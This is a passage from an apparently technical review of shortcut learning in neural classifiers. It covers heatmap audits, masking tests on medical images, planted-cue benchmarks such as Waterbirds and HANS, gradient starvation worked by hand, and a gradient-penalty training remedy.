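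The original version of SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, which suits a tag that is always in the same corner but not a cue that moves around. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, added a measure of similarity that ignores shifts and rotations. They applied the method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 1.3 million images, and ranked the categories by how cleanly their heatmaps separated into groups. "Laptop" came first because it includes a set of computer-generated laptops in identical poses. An analyst can use a clean separation like this to decide where to look, but still has to judge whether the group reflects a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that SpRAy has no statistical test for the dataset as a whole, so the analyst also has to judge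 whether a pattern could be due to chance.

### Shortcuts inherited from models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned its shortcut from pictures that people had labelled "horse". Many developers now start from a foundation model, which somebody else has trained on a huge collection of images without such labels. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers.

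Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in the representations themselves. They used an extension of LRP that divides the similarity between two images' representations among pairs of regions, one from each image. They found that PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, represented pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of written annotations that appeared on both images.

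The team's COVID-19 classifier, built on PubMedCLIP, averaged 88.6% accuracy over positive and negative cases. It correctly labeled every test image from NIH, all of which were negative. The only other source had both positive and negative images, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of its 25 negative ones (40%). The sample is small, but the result fits the explanation that the classifier was using text that appeared on the X-rays of both positive and negative patients.

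Kauffmann and colleagues found the same reliance on text in CLIP, the general-purpose image model on which PubMedCLIP is based. They trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they pasted a logo onto every picture. The logo hardly affected classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but these models' representations of fish pictures responded to the people holding the fish and barely to the fish themselves. On a subset in which every picture contained a person, so that the presence of people no longer helped, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Some of that drop may be because these pictures are harder, since a network trained with labels in the ordinary way also lost two percentage points.

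Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts mainly to the training task. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and text in an image often helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough to do that.

The fault passes to every system built on the model because the small classifier on top can only use what the representation contains. If the representation contains a lot of information about people and little about fish, a fish classifier is likely to rely on people, however carefully its developer labels the fish. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the team's own institute, BIFOLD, calls foundation models "a single point of failure" for this reason. Repairing the underlying model can therefore help the systems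 built on it. After the team removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the truck classifier scored 85.0% even with the logo on every picture.

The team found a similar problem in programs that detect defects in factory products by learning from images of flawless ones and flagging whatever differs. One program based part of its scores on fine pixel noise in the background. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed the noise away, the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such effects are widespread in models trained without labels. That claim is too strong for defect detection, where *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every model it examined.

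### Whether a heatmap depends on the model at all

A heatmap that highlights the horse in a photo may not show what the classifier learned, because a program that only traced the outlines of objects would highlight the horse too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. In the other, they trained a network on images whose labels they had shuffled. The network could memorise these labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

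The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from the last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive parts of the gradient, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed however many layers the team randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

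Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the scores changed sign in many places and no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. The object's shape survives because a black background has pixel values of zero, which makes its scores zero whatever the gradient is. This matters for LRP because one version of it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in a common type of network. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different version for their neural networks, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

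*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Its tests used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different heatmaps for a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it first appeared. Passing either version of the test is still only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can change with the weights and yet reflect them poorly.

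### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Researchers usually demonstrate a heatmap method by showing that it highlights a shortcut they already know about, but an auditor normally doesn't know what the shortcut is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, always on images from one category. To confirm that a classifier depended on the shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the answer switched to that category. They counted a classifier as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

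They then measured how closely heatmaps of images with the tag matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty classifier | Hand X-rays, sound classifier | Dogs, faulty classifier | Dogs, sound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
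| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it. They also highlighted it when the classifier did not, and for the dogs it made almost no difference. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone also removes the tag and checks the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. With the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even for researchers who knew what to look for.

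The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. People who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it 3, whether or not they had been warned. Only the group that had been warned and had used TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a feature that the user names in advance.

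Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know what the shortcut is. This slightly understates the usefulness of heatmaps, since people without a warning rated the sound classifier 4 and the faulty one 3, though a 3 would not have kept the faulty classifier out of use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure the same ability and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

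### Masking the lungs and the optic disc

An auditor who cannot guess the shortcut may still know which part of the image should matter. In masking, the auditor covers that part and checks whether the classifier can still classify the image correctly. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used masking to test the classification of five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs), on 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection.

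Classifiers trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle blacked out around the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so age and sex alone do not account for the result. Classifiers trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. On the lungs alone, they scored near or below chance for three of the five conditions.

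Some of this may have causes other than shortcuts. Effusion collects around the lungs, so part of it may remain visible outside the mask, and doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by looking at the heart, which lies partly outside the lungs. A cut-out pair of lungs is also unlike anything in the training data, and its sharp edges may distort the network's predictions. The pneumonia result is harder to explain without shortcuts, because the classifier stayed above chance until almost the whole image was black.

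The team's other test used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. They look especially at the size of the cup, the hollow at the disc's center, relative to the whole disc.

| Images used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
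| Disc only, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc removed along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed with a rectangle | 0.44 |

These scores are about what one would expect from a classifier that uses the disc, but it could be using the disc's size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks for only the glaucoma patients or only the healthy ones. The AUC of the classifier trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so this classifier is evidently very sensitive to the size of the visible area. The test doesn't show how much of its original 0.78 came from size, because the enlargement made size far more informative than it normally is. But it shows that a classifier can use the wrong feature in the right part of the image, which neither masking the disc nor a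 heatmap centred on the disc would reveal.

### Combining detectors

Since each method has its own blind spots and false alarms, an auditor might run several and see whether they agree. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present a toolkit with more than 20 detectors, most of which work on a model's representations and need no access to its inner workings. Write *E* for the representation, *Y* for the correct label and *A* for an attribute such as the patient's sex. The detectors look for signs that

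I(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0,

meaning that the representation carries information about the attribute beyond what the label already gives away.

Cajas and colleagues first tested 12 detectors on artificial data. Three of them raised an alarm every time on data with no shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but reduced sensitivity. Only five detectors responded to a weak shortcut, so the rule missed it. Seven or eight responded to a moderate shortcut, and the count never went above eight because the other four detectors depend on information that the artificial data lacked. Since three detectors always fired and four never did, the seven-vote rule in effect required four of the other five to agree.

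On real chest X-rays from one collection, six to eight of 13 detectors found the patient's sex in the representations of each of the seven models tested. Excluding the three detectors that always fire, three to five of the remaining ten found it. The results for age were identical to those for race in every model. Cajas and colleagues regard this as a weakness of counting yes-or-no votes, which hides differences in strength.

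Combining detectors mainly reduces false alarms. It doesn't find shortcuts nobody has thought of, because these tests need a label for each attribute they check. An auditor who has recorded sex, age and race can test for those, but not for an unnoticed source tag. As with the photoacoustic devices, a representation may contain information that the final classifier never uses.

### What an auditor can infer from a clean heatmap

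Suppose the heatmap for the pneumonia patient at hospital A is bright over the fluid in her lung and dark everywhere else. This shows that the method attributed the output mainly to that part of the image. It is stronger evidence of what the classifier relied on if someone has tested the method against known shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports such a test of a new attribution method, using classifiers trained with a planted shortcut in varying proportions of the images. The method gave genuine features lower scores for classifiers whose accuracy fell more on images without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. If a method with that record produces a heatmap that highlights only genuine features, the heatmap is reasonable evidence that the classifier did not rely on a shortcut of the same kind.

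A heatmap that highlights the fluid in a patient's scan is not evidence that the classifier used the fluid, because the scanner may have left a trace in the same pixels. The heatmap also does not show that the classifier avoids shortcuts on other patients' images. Most of the horse pictures had no source tag, so an auditor who sampled only those would have missed the classifier's reliance on the tag.

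A heatmap also cannot highlight something that is missing from the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, although the missing patch had caused the errors. Similarly, a classifier could miss a sick patient because her X-ray lacks hospital A's marker, and the heatmap might highlight only her lungs.

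The auditor can learn more by changing only the suspected feature. If removing the marker changes the patient's diagnosis to "no pneumonia", the marker made the difference, whatever the heatmap looked like. If the diagnosis stays the same, the classifier did not need the marker in her case. It may still have relied on other clues to the hospital, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify where it came from.

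## Experiments with planted cues, and why training finds shortcuts

An auditor who examines a hospital's X-rays never has a complete list of the features a classifier could have used. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They add a feature to the training examples, choose how often it agrees with the label, train a classifier, and test it on examples where the cue indicates the wrong label. If accuracy collapses when only the cue has changed, the classifier relied on the cue. Bender and colleagues used part of this design when they varied how strongly the photoacoustic device predicted the disease.

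Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, used a common version with handwritten digits. The classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit was either red or green. Colour matched the label on 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images. A network trained on both sets got 91.1% of the training images right but only 23.7% of the test images. A network trained on grey digits got 73.0% of the test images right, so the shapes contained enough information to do much better.

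A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that used shape alone could score at most 75%, less than colour alone would score in training. Any method that only maximises training accuracy will therefore use colour.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which the core feature is enough to predict the label. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). As in Steinmann and colleagues' example, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The other group sizes below are approximations based on the 95% split.

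| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured its accuracy on each of the four groups. The lowest of the four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. For comparison, the first row of the next table gives the scores of a rule that uses only the background.

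| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 0% |
| Network after one pass through the training images | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Network after 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the network's scores were close to those of the background rule. Longer training helped a lot, but the network still got 40% of the worst group wrong. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group, make up only 1.2% of the images, so getting every one of them wrong would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

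By the end of training, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised some of these exceptions, which would not help it classify new ones.

Waterbirds has since become a common test for remedies. The same gap also appears in data without planted cues. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, a figure that can be calculated only if someone thinks to sort the photographs by sex.

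### A constructed test for a natural cue

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and construct only the test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that classifiers answered "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule correctly says that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly says that it implies "The judge paid the actor".

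McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in MNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs used for training, where this rule gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. About half of those 261 had a negation in only the first sentence, so a classifier could handle them by learning a second crude rule about negation.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule, in which the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first or a complete grammatical unit of it. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs. Four classifiers trained on MNLI scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's ordinary test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules failed. Guessing would give about 50%, so scores this low are good evidence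 that the classifiers were following the wrong rules.

People could judge most of the sentences correctly, with those recruited online getting 76% right and linguists 97%. The online group did about equally well whether or not the rules worked. A lack of grammatical ability also doesn't explain the classifiers' failure well. The best of the four was built on BERT, a 2018 language model that had done well on tests of telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs that just swapped the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the classifiers did very well on HANS. They may have learned only the templates, but BERT also improved on another team's sentences with a different vocabulary and construction. The original training data had apparently done too little to make BERT use grammatical information it could already represent.

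*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, Benjamin Heinzerling's article in The Gradient, describes another BERT result that depended on shortcuts. Niven and Kao got 77% from BERT on a test of understanding arguments, but became suspicious of the score. BERT still scored 71% on inputs that lacked the claim and the reason, which should have made the question unanswerable. It was using single words such as "not" to pick the answers. On a version of the test in which such words carried no information, its accuracy fell to chance.

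Far stronger language models have replaced BERT, so these scores are out of date. The researchers' method for exposing the shortcuts still applies to newer models, as do most of the explanations below.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

A classifier may use a cue because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately. They gave each artificial example two hidden numbers, a shortcut z<sub>s</sub> and a core feature z<sub>c</sub>, and built the input from them as

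x = α<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>.

Here w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>c</sub> are fixed random directions, and the multipliers α set how large each feature is in the input. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the hidden number matches the label. The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would.

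When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. With enough amplification, they also relied more on a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models, which only compute a weighted sum of their inputs.

A network trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square also relied too much on whichever shape was bigger, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less well. On images from Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. They did better on birds against the wrong background when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed its colour. This may help explain the medical results, since a scanner leaves traces over most of an X-ray, while a sign of disease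 may occupy only a small part of it.

A feature can also be easy because it requires only a simple rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the categories as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all the negative examples lie to the left of zero and all the positive ones to the right, and six if the two categories alternate in seven bands.

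To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples. In one dataset they gave a network one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient by itself to classify the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 others had no effect. They saw the same pattern with images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful cue.

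In these two experiments the simple feature was as predictive as the rest, so relying on it did not lower accuracy on the ordinary test. Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features still predicted it perfectly. Networks still used only the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed, so they were able to learn the complex features, but the simple one had prevented it. Training several networks and combining their outputs did not help, because each had learned the same shortcut.

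### A case worked by hand

A two-weight classifier is enough to show how training can favor the less reliable of two cues. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1. The core feature always equals 0.1*y*, so it is reliable but small. The shortcut equals *y* in 95% of the examples and −*y* in the other 5%. The classifier multiplies the core feature by a weight w<sub>c</sub> and the shortcut by a weight w<sub>s</sub>, adds the two products, and predicts the sign of the sum.

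Call *y* times this total the margin, *m*. It is positive when the answer is right. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>), by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the average over all examples of

*y* × feature × 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

Both weights start at zero, so *m* = 0 and the last factor is ½ for every example. The first gradients are

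- core: ½ × 0.1 = 0.05
- shortcut: ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45.

The weight on the shortcut, the worse predictor, grows nine times faster than the core weight. The shortcut's effect on the output is 90 times larger, because the classifier multiplies the core weight by a feature value of only 0.1. After one step, the classifier follows the shortcut every time and is right on 95% of the examples. With a step size of 1, training continues roughly as follows.

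| Step | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 1.5 | 100% |

The classifier gets the exceptions right once 0.1w<sub>c</sub> exceeds w<sub>s</sub>, which happens after about 2,400 steps. Until then, its accuracy stays at 95%, and a developer who saw no improvement for 2,000 steps might reasonably stop training.

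The classifier learns the core feature slowly because the feature's values are small. If the feature equalled *y* instead of 0.1*y*, the first gradients would be 0.5 for the core feature and 0.45 for the shortcut, and the classifier would label every example correctly from the first step. A developer usually can't fix this by enlarging the core feature, because nobody knows which combination of pixels to enlarge in a real image.

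Given unlimited time, training would end up ignoring the shortcut. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, gradient descent with this loss gradually approaches the largest-margin solution, which keeps the closest example as far as possible from the boundary. If the weights are scaled so that w<sub>c</sub>² + w<sub>s</sub>² = 1, the smallest margin is 0.1w<sub>c</sub> − |w<sub>s</sub>|, because a shortcut weight of either sign reduces the margin on some examples. This is largest when w<sub>s</sub> = 0 and w<sub>c</sub> = 1, so the largest-margin solution uses only the core feature. The model relies on the shortcut only because training stops before reaching that limit.

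Convergence is extremely slow. The shortcut weight settles near 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing ever more slowly. The shortcut's share of the output therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves a general version of this result and shows that a stronger correlation slows the decline further.

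Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models and proved that wide linear networks have none in a simplified setting. This need not conflict with the result above, because their proof concerns how sensitive the learned function is to each feature and doesn't track the early steps of training. For networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the same theory predicts a bias. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* rises with its predictivity, so a large enough *a* can make up for a low *μ*.

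### Why the core feature learns more slowly

The factor 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), which shrinks as the classifier becomes confident about an example, also explains why the core feature takes so long to catch up. By step 100, the shortcut has reduced this factor from 0.5 to about 0.05 for 95% of the examples. Those examples still contain the core feature, but they now contribute a tenth as much to learning it. The core weight takes about 2,400 steps to reach 18, compared with about 690 without the shortcut.

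Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this effect gradient starvation. They used the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later gave it a more general definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*<sub>2</sub>\*/d(*s*<sub>1</sub>²) < 0,

where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the strength of feature 1 and *z*<sub>2</sub>\* is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the examples mix both. The proof covers two features in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, with a penalty on large weights.

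They illustrate it with a network that learns chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows gives the right move on every page, so once the network learns to do this, it makes no more errors and has no signal left from which to learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess as well, not from learning the arrows.

Starvation can also be useful if the strongest feature remains predictive after training, because a starved network is less likely to have learned accidental patterns among the weaker features.

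### When more training does not help

Longer training often doesn't remove shortcuts, although the worked case might suggest that it does. Nagarajan and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers on digits with a planted cue and found that these also relied on the cue, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the categories perfectly.

Their explanation starts from the number of examples that the core features have to fit. A largest-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1. With real images, these weights grow as the training set grows, probably because a larger set contains more hard examples. Suppose 95% of the examples agree with the cue. A classifier that uses only core features needs weights large enough to fit the whole training set. It can use smaller weights if it gives the cue some weight,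 which takes care of the 95%, and uses core features mainly for the exceptions, which are few enough to fit with small weights.

Let *r* be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for a cue with values 1 and −1, the cue's weight in the largest-margin solution lies between

1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1.

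If *r* = 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier does not use the cue. If *r* = 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. In the worked case, every example has a core feature of the same size, so the exceptions require core weights as large as the full set does, and *r* = 1. Real images vary, so the worked case is more favorable than real data.

The two mechanisms normally occur together, but Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the slow-training effect. They made a balanced set in which every image appeared once with the cue agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. Then they copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Copying adds no new hard examples and leaves the largest-margin solution unchanged, yet networks trained on the copied set relied more on the cue. Developers who face both effects may therefore need more than one remedy.

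### Same test score, different shortcuts

These theories explain why training tends towards a shortcut, but not exactly which model a particular training run will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

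They give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. In the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. The early data cannot distinguish the two pairs, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

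Neural networks have millions of such undetermined quantities. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. A larger network trained on far more data still showed the effect.

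They also found it in medical and language systems. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. They measured a shortcut in BERT directly by checking whether the model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor walking as more similar to one about a man walking or to one about a woman walking. Across 100 versions trained with different seeds, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary similarity test.

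D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut improves the test score, as colour did for the digits. In those cases, every well-trained copy will use the shortcut, so the developer has to change the data or the goal of training. With underspecification, a sound model with the same score may exist, but the procedure has no way to select it. An audit of one copy is also weak evidence about the next, so a hospital that retrains its classifier should test it again for shortcuts even if the data and the score have not changed.

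### Errors or real patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative to seeing shortcuts as mistakes. It studies adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The paper calls a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label *y*, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst alteration an attacker may make. The paper claims that ordinary images contain many useful features that are not robust and that people cannot see.

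To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier put it in a different category, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The invisible changes must therefore have contained something that distinguishes cats from dogs in that collection. The researchers conclude that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

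Several replies accept part of this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are less alien than they first appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another class of altered images, which exploit blind spots in one particular network and use no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

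Their experiment rules out that such features are just noise a network has memorised. But they may still not be legitimate grounds for a decision, since a classifier that relied on a hospital's marker would also do well on test images from the same source as its training images.

Whether a shortcut is an error therefore depends on the standard. Judged by accuracy on the training data, using colour to classify the digits was correct, and the fault lay in what the researchers had asked for. Shah and colleagues' networks failed even by that standard, because they reached 95% accuracy when 100% was possible. Hermann and colleagues' networks also relied on shortcuts more than the statistics justified. So bad data explains some shortcuts, but networks can also learn them from data that would support a better solution.

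### From planted cues to natural ones

Experiments with planted cues prove that a kind of network can rely on a kind of feature, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice, partly because researchers choose cues that are convenient to study. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work on simplicity bias used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers can shuffle or remove a digit pasted above a truck without changing the truck, but the trace a scanner leaves on an image runs through the same pixels as the lungs, and nobody can reverse it without changing something else.

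Experimenters also choose how severe the test is. Completely reversing a cue shows clearly whether a model relies on it, but few real correlations reverse. A classifier that gets 23.7% when red and green switch roles might lose only a few points in a hospital where the old correlation has merely weakened. Worst-group accuracy is more informative here because the groups already exist in the data. It still needs to be weighted by how often each group will appear, though this weighting does not reduce the risk to a patient in the worst group.

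Experiments with planted cues can also make the problem look narrower than it is, because a classifier can fail even when no irrelevant feature correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of the photographs in a set of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When every test image was green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple rules can harm one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are harder for the model to learn.

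## Training methods that penalise or remove reliance on marked features

Suppose a developer finds that a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's marker. Collecting new X-rays without the marker would help, but it is slow and sometimes impossible, so the developer can change the goal of training instead. The goal of ordinary training is only to reduce wrong answers, and the marker helps with that. Researchers have therefore added a second goal, which is to keep the classifier from relying on features that people have marked as ones it must not use.

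### A penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a penalty that many later methods adapt. The developer supplies a mask *A*, a table with one row for each training example and one column for each input feature, such as a pixel. The entry A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if feature *d* should not matter for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

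L = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> ln ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> ln ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>².

Here y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if example *n* belongs to category *k* and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the classifier gives to that category. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last discourages large weights θ. The middle term, which is new, measures how much the log probabilities would change if a marked feature changed slightly, and squares the result for each such feature. Unmarked features add nothing because their entries in *A* are zero.

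Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients on the relevant features as well, because a good classifier often has small gradients there when it is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because people's marks can be imprecise. If someone marks a few useful pixels by mistake, the classifier can still use them, although it is penalised for doing so.

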